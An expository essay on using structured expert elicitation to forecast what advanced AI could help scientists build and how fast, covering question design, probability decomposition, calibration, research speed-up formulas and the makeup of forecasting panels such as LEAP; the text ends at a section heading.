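# Asking scientists what advanced AI could build: methods of expert elicitation and their record

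## What scientists are asked, and what a calibrated answer is

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, usually as probabilities, about quantities that nobody can yet measure. Nuclear engineers have used it to estimate how often a reactor might fail, and volcanologists to judge the chance of an eruption. The organisers write precise questions, choose people who know the field, interview them in a way meant to limit common errors of judgment, and combine the answers by a rule. In recent years, researchers have used the procedure to ask biologists, chemists, physicists and security specialists what advanced AI could help people to build, and by when.

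Forecasts on that subject differ widely. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) compares two of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. In the same year, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.55 percent in total over a decade, and GDP by at most 0.90 percent. He left out any effect of AI on science because large advances of that sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". His productivity estimate was still 0.55 percent in June 2026, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Acemoglu said then that large gains would need something close to artificial general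 intelligence, a system that matches people at nearly every task.

The two forecasts differ partly because they concern different quantities. Acemoglu's covers the whole economy over ten years, with whatever AI those years bring. Amodei's, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, begins only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, including directing laboratory experiments, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Under those conditions, biology could advance rapidly while GDP barely changed for some years. In October 2026 Acemoglu agreed that AI is "potentially very important and transformative" (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). But the two still disagree about whether AI will change how scientists make discoveries within a decade.

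### Who knows enough to answer

AI researchers can see how fast models improve and what the next ones will probably do, and people outside the field can easily underrate both. Amodei complains that biologists tend to think of AI as a way to analyse data, when the forecast concerns a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has them run, and invents new methods of measurement. A scientist's answer about advanced AI is of little use if they are picturing a better statistics package, however much they know about biology.

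AI researchers mostly lack knowledge of the obstacles. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in a November 2026 video for investors, Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible. Journalists at *MIT Technology Review* gave a reason, relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026): a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip. That would leave less than three years to find treatments for four large groups of diseases, and no time to make them and get them to patients. However, seven years is how long testing takes for today's drugs under today's rules. People who run trials could estimate how much shorter it would be for a drug with a very large effect, but neither side in this exchange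 asked them to.

Agrawal and colleagues note that the heads of AI companies may sincerely be too optimistic, and that bold timelines help them raise money. Domain scientists have biases too. They have watched computer scientists promise for thirty years to transform biology, with useful but modest results, and people usually think their own field is harder than others.

Economists who agree about AI's capabilities can still disagree about its effect on growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They still think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Economists can also use the same formula and disagree about the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*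 explains that this is why Acemoglu and another pair of economists, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, reached very different forecasts. This kind of disagreement is encouraging because an input, such as the share of tasks that AI can profitably do (about 5 percent in the near term, by Acemoglu's estimate), is a narrower subject than the future of the economy, and someone may have relevant knowledge of it.

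### Four questions inside one

"Could AI build this?" needs the same treatment. It contains at least four questions, and they call for different experts:

1. Do physical laws allow it?
2. Is there a route to it that people know, or that someone could find?
3. How long would it take with AI doing the thinking?
4. Who would have the materials and the skill?

Physicists can give the firmest answers, often putting the probability close to 0 or 1, because limits such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information apply no matter who designs the technology. But physics also rules out the least, so it is almost no help to a patient to know that a cure for Alzheimer's would break no physical law.

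It is much harder to judge whether a route exists. The gene-editing method CRISPR began as part of the immune system of bacteria. Amodei points out that biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but that another 25 years passed before anyone saw its use for editing genes in general. From cases like this he argues that biology is short of ingenuity. He estimates that about one major new tool or technique appears each year, that these account for perhaps half of all progress, and that more or better researchers could find them ten times as fast. The history is suggestive, but a list of successes is a biased sample. It leaves out the ideas that brilliant people pursued for decades and that failed because the data were missing or the organism was too complicated. A biologist who knows those failures has evidence that the essay lacks. Amodei more or less concedes this, suggesting that a group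 of domain experts should write a better version.

The question about time is how long research would take if the thinking took no time. Cell cultures would still take days or weeks, animal experiments months and human studies years, and many experiments would still have to wait for the result of the one before. Amodei lists these delays among five limits on what intelligence can speed up; the others are missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as law and habit, and physical law. Agrawal and colleagues, who split research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing and testing, stress that a bottleneck at any stage can limit the output of the whole. They cite a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that if cognitive labour is about a third of GDP, automating all of it without limit would raise output by only 50 percent, because the other two thirds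 of the work would still have to be done. A similar calculation gives a formula for the speed-up of research. So it matters which stage a forecast covers. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, says that AI might cut the time to design a drug from years to months or weeks. He could be right even if testing still takes as many years as it does now.

These limits can loosen over time. AI might help develop laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, or a better system of clinical trials. A biologist who assumes current methods won't change will perhaps be about right for 2030 but too pessimistic about 2045, which is one reason a question needs a date.

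What AI could build also depends on who is using it. A drug company needs factories, regulatory staff and a sales force of several thousand people, so a molecule that an AI model designs in an afternoon may be of no use to a small laboratory. One capable organisation is enough for a beneficial technology, but for a dangerous one, such as a new pathogen, a government mainly wants to know how many people could make it. AI may change that number without changing what the best laboratories can do. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with AI compared with what they can do without it. Suppose that 10 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task using the internet alone, and 15 of 50 complete it using the internet and an AI model. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. To measure uplift, researchers must count how many novices succeed without AI as well as how many succeed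 with it.

People who argue about feasibility are often answering different questions on this list. Lauterbach's "impossible" is a claim about time, and it is compatible with the view that the cures exist and that AI will eventually find them.

### Putting a number on a judgment

A probability here is a degree of belief, because 2036 will happen only once and nobody can count how often a cure arrives by then. An expert who gives the cure a probability of 0.3 should be about equally willing to bet on it arriving by 2036 or on drawing a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls in 100, if both bets offer the same prize. Verbal estimates are a poor substitute for numbers because "unlikely" can mean 5 percent to one scientist and 35 percent to another.

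When experts estimate a quantity such as a number of years, they usually give quantiles. A quantile is a value that the true quantity falls below with a stated probability. Suppose a cancer researcher is asked how long a new kind of vaccine would take to go from first design to approval, and answers 4 years for the 5% quantile, 9 for the 50% quantile (the median) and 20 for the 95% quantile. The researcher thinks there is a one in twenty chance that it takes less than 4 years, and the same chance that it takes more than 20. The range from 4 to 20 years is a 90% interval.

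Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an expert gives 90% intervals for ten quantities whose true values are later learned, about nine of the intervals should contain them. A perfectly calibrated expert would score seven or fewer about 7 percent of the time by chance, so seven hits are a reason for mild suspicion. A score of five or fewer would happen by chance about once in 600 tries, and almost certainly means that the expert's intervals are too narrow. Ten questions are not enough for finer distinctions. An expert whose "90%" intervals contain the true value only 80 percent of the time will still get eight or more right in about two sets out of three. Some methods use the same comparison to score experts and decide how much weight each one gets.

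Calibration alone is easy to achieve and can be worthless. An expert who says that every technology will take between one day and ten thousand years will rarely be wrong. Estimates also need to be informative, and they are more informative when the expert concentrates probability more narrowly. Narrowing an interval makes it more useful but also more likely to miss the true value, so a good expert gives intervals as narrow as the evidence permits.

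The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the usual measure of forecasts for events that either happen or do not. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.3 for an event that happens scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score; someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. Because the difference is squared, experts get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. An expert who believes 0.3 and says so has an expected score of 0.21, whereas rounding down to "it won't happen" gives an expected score of 0.30. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since events with a probability of 0.3 happen three times in ten, so telling skill from luck requires an average over many forecasts.

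Forecasts about AI also depend on how good AI becomes. Some, such as Amodei's prediction about biology, are conditional forecasts, which give a probability on the assumption that something else has happened. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes the same conditional approach to the whole economy. If AI changes modestly, it adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030; if AI is doing almost half of today's cognitive work by then, growth reaches 15 percent a year. These figures become predictions only when someone also estimates how likely each path is.

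Conditional questions let each group of experts answer for what it knows. For example, AI researchers might give a probability of 0.5 that AI reaches a certain level by 2030. Biologists might give a probability of 0.4 to some treatment by 2040 if AI reaches that level by 2030, and 0.1 if it does not. The overall probability of the treatment is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. This works only if the biologists have a clear picture of the AI they are supposed to assume, and "powerful AI" in Amodei's sense combines several properties that could easily arrive in different years.

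### Why the answers are hard to check

Weather forecasters learn by the next morning whether they were right, but most questions about feasibility offer no such quick feedback. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs to 2034. Even if everyone agreed that Amodei's 5 to 10 years began at the end of 2026, they would end between 2031 and 2036, after many of the decisions that depend on the forecast. A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never comes true. Building something proves that it was possible in principle, but another twenty years without it would be only weak evidence against the claim.

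Forecasts about dangerous technologies are even harder to check. Researchers cannot ethically test whether a group of amateurs with an AI model could cause a pandemic. If a forecast puts the probability of an attack at 0.3, a government tightens its controls in response, and no attack follows, the forecast may have been mistaken, it may have been lucky, or it may have prevented the attack by prompting those controls.

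An organiser who cannot check the answer has to rely on weaker evidence. Some of it comes from the procedure: whether the question had one meaning, whether the panel included people who know the obstacles, and whether anyone asked them why they might be wrong. The rest comes from related questions whose answers can be checked sooner. For example, Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, raised $5 billion in November 2026 and, according to Newsroom America, had yet to begin a human trial. A drug developer can predict today whether it will start one by the end of 2027, and anyone can check that prediction in a year or so. If an expert does badly on twenty such questions, that is a good reason to distrust their predictions about 2040. Doing well is less conclusive, since skill at judging next year's trials may not carry over to technologies that nobody has designed yet. The most direct way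 to test whether it does is to look at what scientists predicted decades ago about technologies that have since arrived or failed to arrive.

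## Writing questions about what AI could build and how fast

Nobody can check a forecast if it isn't clear what the forecaster was predicting. Suppose an organiser asks ten chemists, "Could AI find a cheap replacement for iridium in making hydrogen?" Some electrolysers, the machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, need iridium as a catalyst (a material that speeds up a reaction without being used up), and iridium is one of the rarest metals on Earth. Two chemists who agree on the chemistry could still answer differently, because one might be thinking of materials that work for an afternoon in a laboratory and say yes, while the other is thinking of a factory that has to run for ten years and says no.

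### From a loose question to a finished one

The organiser first has to define the product and how well it must perform. "A cheap replacement" might become a catalyst that contains no precious metal, in a cell that carries 1 ampere per square centimetre at no more than 1.9 volts and needs at most 0.05 volts more after 5,000 hours. (These figures are illustrative. People who build electrolysers should choose the real ones.) The endurance requirement rules out the most materials, because many can split water for a while before the acid in the cell dissolves them.

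The question next needs a date and a test of success. The date might be 31 December 2032, and the test might be that two laboratories with no ties to the developer have run the cell and published the result. Without a test, "find" could refer to a promising simulation, a paper or a product on sale, and these can be years apart. The test also affects the probability. Running a cell for 5,000 hours takes seven months, so even a perfect catalyst that a team first makes in July 2032 would miss the deadline.

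The organiser then states what AI can do, and finally who is using it and with what resources. For example, the users might be ten chemists with $20 million, an ordinary university electrochemistry laboratory, and one robotic line that makes and tests samples. If the organiser leaves out the resources, experts will probably imagine more money along with better AI, since a world with very capable AI may also invest heavily in research.

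*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) contains similar instructions for AI agents that split a forecasting question into smaller ones. Each sub-question needs a title, the background a forecaster must know, and exact rules for deciding the answer. It also has to make sense on its own, because the colleagues who forecast it never see the original question. Organisers of human panels could apply the same rule and revise any question that only people at the drafting meeting would understand.

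### Why the organiser must supply the AI assumption

If a question doesn't specify how capable AI will be, a chemist has to assume something, and the answer then mixes beliefs about chemistry with beliefs about AI. Suppose one chemist thinks there is a 0.2 chance of very capable AI by 2028, and gives the catalyst a probability of 0.6 with such AI and 0.1 without it. The overall answer is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. A second chemist gives such AI a probability of 0.5, and the catalyst 0.3 with it and 0.1 without it. That answer is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. The two answers match, although the chemists disagree by a factor of two about how likely the catalyst is with very capable AI, which is what the organiser wanted to learn.

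Two experts can also give different answers even though they agree about the chemistry. If the colleague shared the first chemist's views on chemistry but thought capable AI had a 0.8 chance, the colleague's answer would be 0.50. An organiser might mistake this for a dispute about catalysts and have them debate chemistry, when they disagree only about how likely capable AI is.

One way to state the assumption is to suppose, as DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory does in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task they can do with a computer. The paper sets aside whether or when this will happen, so a chemist can reason from the assumption without having any opinion about AI progress. But the organiser still has to say what the AI can do in a laboratory. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026),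 in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 scientists about physical work in laboratories and in the field. The scientists thought that AI could not match the tacit knowledge of human experts, such as a roboticist improvising repairs at a remote volcano. Some also thought that their procedures, such as surgery on rodents' brains, were too delicate to risk an AI error. Scientists with these views will give quite different answers depending on whether they imagine a chatbot or a skilled robot.

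For the catalyst, the organiser might write: "From January 2028, the team has AI agents that match the best chemists at anything a chemist can do at a computer, and take a tenth of the time. The agents can operate the robotic line. People do all other laboratory work." The finished set of questions would then be:

1. Does any material without precious metals meet the performance standard?
2. If one exists, will the team have made it by 31 December 2032?
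3. If the team has made it by then, will two independent laboratories also have confirmed the 5,000-hour result by that date?
4. If the team eventually succeeds, how many months after January 2028 will the confirmation come? Give the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

Experts answer questions 2 to 4 twice, once assuming the AI described and once assuming AI stays as it was in December 2026. The difference between the two answers is their estimate of what better AI adds. Question 1 needs only one answer, since AI doesn't change which materials exist. An expert who wants to change that answer depending on the AI has misunderstood the question, which is useful to find out early.

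### Multiplying the parts

The first three questions form a chain:

P(success) = P(possible) × P(route found, given possible) × P(built by the date, given a route)

Here "built" includes passing the test. If a chemist answers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 with advanced AI, the probability of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the same chemist answers 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 with 2026 AI, the probability is 0.048. So this chemist thinks better AI would make success about three times as likely, mostly by improving the chance of finding a route. The dispute over molecular manufacturing, by contrast, was mainly about whether the technology was possible at all.

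Multiplying probabilities compounds their errors. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* that if two factors are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. With three such factors, the product is 73 percent too high. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and three factors with typical errors of 20 percent give a product with a typical error of about 35 percent. But one expert's errors are rarely independent, because someone who overrates AI will probably overrate it at every step where AI matters.

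The conditions "given possible" and "given a route" are easy to lose when different people answer different questions. Suppose an engineer gets question 3 without its condition and estimates the chance that laboratories confirm a catalyst by 2032. The engineer doubts that anyone will find a route, so sensibly answers 0.16. Multiplying that by 0.8 and 0.5 counts the same doubts twice and gives 0.064.

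Even with the right wording, experts may not fully account for what the condition implies. If a team has found a route by 2032, the AI was probably good, the team was competent and the chemistry was easier than people feared. These all make the team more likely to pass the test as well. An expert who reconsiders might raise the probability of passing, given that a route has been found, from 0.4 to 0.6, which would raise the final answer from 0.16 to 0.24.

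A chain also leaves out any route that its writer didn't think of. Suppose five families of catalyst each have a 0.1 chance of working. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If all five depend on the same unknown fact about how metals dissolve in acid, that probability could be as low as 0.1. A chain that follows one family will give 0.1 in both cases.

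### Does breaking a question down help?

There are good reasons to expect that splitting a question into parts would improve the estimates. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) notes that people often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and multiplying the probabilities of the parts corrects this. People may also know a good deal about the parts of a problem when they know almost nothing about the whole.

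Early experiments suggested that breaking a question into parts improves estimates. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon asked 151 students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half of the students answered directly. The others estimated quantities such as the population, the share who smoked and how much each smoker used, and the researchers calculated the answer from these. The decomposed estimates were significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. On the tobacco question, 64 percent of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of the decomposed ones. Decomposition helped most on the questions the students knew least about.

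MacGregor and Armstrong tested 280 people on ten problems and found that this advantage had limits. Decomposition helped on five of six problems with very large and unfamiliar answers. For the number of car accidents in a year, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. But decomposition made answers worse on three of four problems with smaller numbers. For yearly immigration from Argentina, the error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47, because the parts were no easier to estimate than the total and their errors weren't independent.

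Splitting a question into parts helps only if the parts are easier to answer than the whole. Questions about advanced AI seem to be good candidates, since hardly anyone has a reliable intuition about the answer, but some of their parts may be hard too. A chemist may have a good sense of how long it takes to test a catalyst but very little idea whether a material that nobody has made can exist. The probability that the material is possible is then the least reliable estimate, but asking for it separately at least shows what the chemist doesn't know.

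Those experiments concerned single best guesses. *Divide and conquer?* (1993) examined whole ranges and found that decomposition improved neither the accuracy of people's medians nor their calibration. People set their ranges too low when they answered directly and too high when they answered in parts.

For probabilities, the best evidence is on a different kind of decomposition from the chain. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by giving probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers then combined. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the test. The calculation with and without advanced AI combines probabilities in the same way, by taking a weighted average. Averaging tends to shrink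 random errors and pull extreme answers towards the middle, whereas a chain multiplies the probabilities. The result therefore supports asking for conditional probabilities more than it supports long chains.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looked for tests of chains of questions for yes-or-no forecasts and found almost none. It cites several critics who argue that such chains reliably give answers that are too low, and a 2006 review that warns of harm when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra questions tire people out.

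In a more recent test on real forecasts, *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) asked 96 people in April 2019 about three events in the next 30 days, including whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election. Participants first gave a direct probability. Then they estimated her chance of winning and the lowest chance at which she would take the risk, and the researchers combined these numbers using four rules. Three of the rules produced better forecasts than the direct answers. The fourth did worse because it assumed that she would always make the choice with the higher expected value, which turned almost every forecast into 0 or 1. Recombining the parts helped the weaker forecasters but harmed the best ones, and about half of the recombined forecasts still scored worse than a constant forecast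 of 0.5. Nearly two thirds of participants gave parts that contradicted their direct answer at least once. Those who revised their direct answers improved them, lowering the average Brier score by 0.05.

The rule that joins the parts matters about as much as the parts do, and the organiser usually chooses it. If experts agree about every part and still disagree about the conclusion, they probably disagree with the organiser's rule. Asking only about the parts of the chain would hide this disagreement. The organiser can guard against this by also asking for the overall probability, showing each expert any conflict between the two answers, and letting the expert decide which to change. This precaution matters even more for risk models of cyberattacks, whose chains are much longer. Consistency seems worth the effort. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* found that analysts' probabilities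 shifted when a description listed an event's parts, and that adjusting the probabilities to be consistent and then combining the analysts' answers cut the average error by 61 percent.

An organiser also has to choose which sub-questions to ask, and a study of language models suggests that this is hard to do in advance. For 59 basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models name the sub-questions that would most affect their forecasts. They then generated many forecasts of each event and listed the points on which the reasoning differed. The two lists overlapped less than if their items had been randomly shuffled between them. Before one game, a model named free throws as decisive, but its forecasts differed on how often one team had forced errors in an earlier match. People may be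 better at this than language models. Even so, organisers could easily start by asking three or four experts to answer the whole question and give reasons, then write the sub-questions about whatever they disagree on.

### How much faster could biomedical research go?

The fullest attempt to ask scientists about speed comes from Vienna. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide a project into nine tasks:

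1. Reviewing existing knowledge
2. Generating hypotheses
3. Designing experiments
4. Getting ethics approval and permits
5. Carrying out experiments
6. Analysing data
7. Interpreting results
8. Writing the paper
9. Publishing it

They count only carrying out experiments as physical work and the rest as cognitive. They collected 20 estimates, from 16 publications, of how much AI and automation speed up research. The estimates fell into two clusters. Many were below 3x, and the authors took 2x as the effect of current AI. The others were far higher, and the authors used these to choose 100x for cognitive work and 25x for physical work as the effect of very advanced AI.

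They call the higher figures conservative, but that is true only for the tasks in those publications. The 100x figure is based on three systems. One wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, where human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours, but writing such an article is very different from choosing a good hypothesis. Some of the figures for physical tasks also measure throughput. A robot that runs 16 samples at once finishes the batch sooner, but each sample may take as long as before.

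Their formula for the length of a project is:

Total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + incompressible time

Incompressible time is time that no machine can shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow. Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, of which 3 are incompressible. If advanced AI speeds up the cognitive work 100x and the other 9 months of laboratory work 25x, the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time. If those 9 months speed up only 2x, it takes 24/100 + 9/2 + 3 = 7.7 months. The table gives the project's length in months for each combination.

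| | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work 2x | Laboratory work 25x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2x | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100x | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Making cognitive work 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster saves less than a week. The 3 months of waiting take up 8 percent of the original project and 83 percent of the accelerated one, and no speed-up of the other work can bring the total below 3 months. The length of the wait therefore matters far more than the exact speed-ups. If 9 of the 12 laboratory months were waiting instead of 3, the same AI would cut the project only to 9.4 months.

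Hebenstreit and colleagues then surveyed eight senior researchers who had each led or coordinated a biomedical study published in a leading journal. Their projects had taken 72 months on average, with 73 percent of the time spent on cognitive tasks. The researchers imagined repeating the project with very advanced AI and rated whether a given speed-up was plausible for each task. The speed-up was 25x for carrying out experiments and 100x for everything else. All seven who answered thought 100x too high for designing experiments, and seven of eight thought it too high for generating hypotheses. Seven of eight also thought 25x too high for carrying out experiments. More of them called 100x plausible for analysing data (five of eight), ethics approval (four of seven) and writing the paper (four of eight). For publishing, three called 100x plausible, three thought it too high and two thought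 it too low.

The researchers also rated 12 possible limits on acceleration. All eight rated the scientific community's capacity to absorb what AI produces as at least a moderate limit; four called it major and two crucial. The paper's abstract describes this as the capacity to absorb new tools, but the survey item was about absorbing, checking and building on a much larger volume of findings. These are different problems, since a laboratory can adopt a new tool in a month and still take years to work out which of ten thousand new results to believe.

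The survey stated its AI assumption, which most discussions of the subject don't do, but the assumption presupposes part of the answer. It describes AI that works with robots and carries out research "at vastly increased speeds", and the experts then had to judge how large the increase would be. For ethics approval and publishing, they also had to assume that institutions would adapt. That may be why their answers made some of the slowest parts of academic life look easy to accelerate. In the comments, one researcher wrote that the speed of peer review "cannot be changed". The eight projects spent an average of nearly 14 months on publishing. If that stayed the same and everything else took no time, research would go only about five times faster. Those months belong in the total only if a project is timed until the journal article appears, rather than until the discovery.

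Eight people are too few to show what biomedical researchers think in general, and all eight described projects that had succeeded. They also saw the figures 100x and 25x before answering, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. I worry more about the rating scale. "Moderate overestimate", the answer five of the eight gave for carrying out experiments, could mean that the true figure is 10x or 2x. In the 36-month example, 10x would lengthen the project only slightly, from 3.6 months to 4.1, while 2x would more than double the original 3.6. The survey could have asked for quantiles of the number of months, which would go directly into the formula.

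Tying each answer to a real project kept the experts from speculating about biology as a whole, but it also made the answers depend on the project. Ratings of biological and physical time limits ranged from insignificant to crucial. One researcher had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had to measure an effect three months after a treatment. A third had lost a year to optimising the wrong thing, and doubted that AI that was faster than humans but no more intelligent would have prevented it. The formula has no term for such mistakes, though avoiding them might save more time than using robots would.

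### Steps that might disappear

The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If some share of a job can't go faster, the whole job can't speed up by more than 1 divided by that share. People who apply the law to science get very different results because they choose different shares. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) assumes that 10 percent of scientific work consists of insights that must come one after another. The limit is then 10x, which matches Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in ten years. This match only weakly supports the forecast, because a share of 5 percent would have given 20x and a share of 20 percent only 5x.

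Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, so doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5 percent. The Vienna survey's figure is fairly close, since its eight researchers had spent about 9 percent of their time on those two tasks. Blekhman and the survey differ mainly on whether AI will also speed up analysis, writing and publishing, and on what counts as part of a project. Blekhman includes the 12 to 18 months it takes to win a grant, which the survey's nine tasks leave out.

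But all of these calculations assume a fixed list of steps. AI might remove some steps altogether by simulating an experiment well enough that nobody needs to do it. Hebenstreit and colleagues left this out because they wanted estimates for research as people do it now. Removing steps could change the answer a great deal. Suppose the 36-month project consists of three equal rounds of experiments, each with a month of waiting, and simulation makes two of them unnecessary. With the same speed-ups, the project takes 24/100 + 3/25 + 1 = 1.4 months. That is 26 times faster than the original 36 months, compared with the formula's limit of 12 times for a fixed list of steps.

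Some fields have no physical steps to remove. DeBardeleben cites a public table of the largest known networks of 126 kinds, which researchers can work on entirely by computer. Researchers replaced 192 of the table's records between January and early October 2026, a sudden increase that coincided with the arrival of AI systems able to search for such networks and check them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts more generally that fields will accelerate at different rates, depending on how easily they can remove the bottlenecks in testing ideas, and suggests using AI to remove some of them.

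Money can remove delays too. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Other laboratories spend weeks on these things, but biology doesn't require the delay, which is another reason to state the budget in the question.

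DeBardeleben argues that simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone tests them, but that researchers still need measurements to know where they can trust it. For the iridium-free catalyst, the slowest step is the 5,000-hour test, and engineers already try to shorten such tests by running cells under harsher conditions. An organiser could ask an electrochemist for the probability that a 500-hour test under those conditions, together with a simulation, would correctly predict which catalysts survive the full 5,000 hours.

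## Choosing scientists and drawing out their judgments

The catalyst panel needs an electrochemist, a theorist, a chemist who makes new oxides, and someone who can explain what the assumed AI can do. An electrochemist who can say whether a 500-hour test predicts the result of a 5,000-hour one may not know whether an iridium-free material exists. A theorist who calculates how oxygen binds to surfaces has a better chance of answering that, and the oxide chemist knows how often a material that looks promising in calculations dissolves once it is made.

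### Who belongs on the panel

Adding a different kind of expert usually helps more than adding another of the same kind. Suppose every expert's estimate has a typical error of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. The average of n experts then has a typical error of:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0.5, perhaps because the chemists trained in similar laboratories and read the same journals, the average of ten has a typical error of 0.74. Asking a hundred lowers it only to 0.71. Ten experts with a ρ of 0.2 do much better, at 0.53. Diversity also helps before averaging, because members of a mixed group can share information and question each other's reasoning, as *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* points out.

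Laboratory experience matters most for questions about who could build something. A policy researcher can list the steps in a protocol for growing a virus, but a virologist who has taught the technique also knows where new students fail and how long they take to notice. A theorist, even one who has never used the equipment, is the better choice for judging whether physical law permits a device.

The people who know a technology best often have money or reputation at stake, so an organiser who excluded everyone with a stake might have nobody left. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a method for groups, the experts instead begin by telling each other about their vested interests, their expertise and the evidence they are relying on, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). This helps the group allow for each expert's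 biases, though it doesn't remove them.

Experts also select themselves by deciding whether to reply. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a forecasting survey, roughly monthly, that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the people invited with those who answered. Among respondents, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays close attention to catastrophic risks, compared with 14 percent of invitees. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of invitees but 8 percent of respondents. Giving the over-represented groups less weight barely changed the results, but weighting corrects only for traits that the organisers measured. For example, if two economists have the same age, employer and affiliations, the one who thinks about AI every day is probably more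 likely to spend 44 minutes (the median for experts) on a survey about it.

### AI experts answering questions about science

In LEAP's second wave, in August and September 2025, respondents forecast what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would involve AI by 2030, what share of new drug sales would come from AI-discovered drugs, and whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Murphy and colleagues recruited from these four communities, none of which is made up of natural scientists. Some members may know a natural science well, but the organisers did not seek out physicists, chemists or biologists.

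This matters more for some questions than for others. Computer scientists can probably judge how fast researchers take up a new tool. Drug sales in 2040, however, depend on trials, regulators and the biology of disease. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, are especially qualified to predict what share of those sales will come from AI-discovered drugs. The median expert put it at 25 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 45 percent.

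Recruiting mathematicians for LEAP's mathematics question would have supplied only part of the expertise it required. The experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a prize problem by 2027, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. The mathematician whom LEAP quotes was sceptical, arguing that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a prize problem can take a whole career. Another domain expert wrote that current AI seemed unable to do such creative work at all. Mathematicians are well placed to judge how hard the problems are, but a computer scientist may know more about how long AI will remain unable to do such work.

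According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute tends to study risks in separate projects so that it can bring in specialists who know the particular risk model.

### Biorisk experts and superforecasters in 2022

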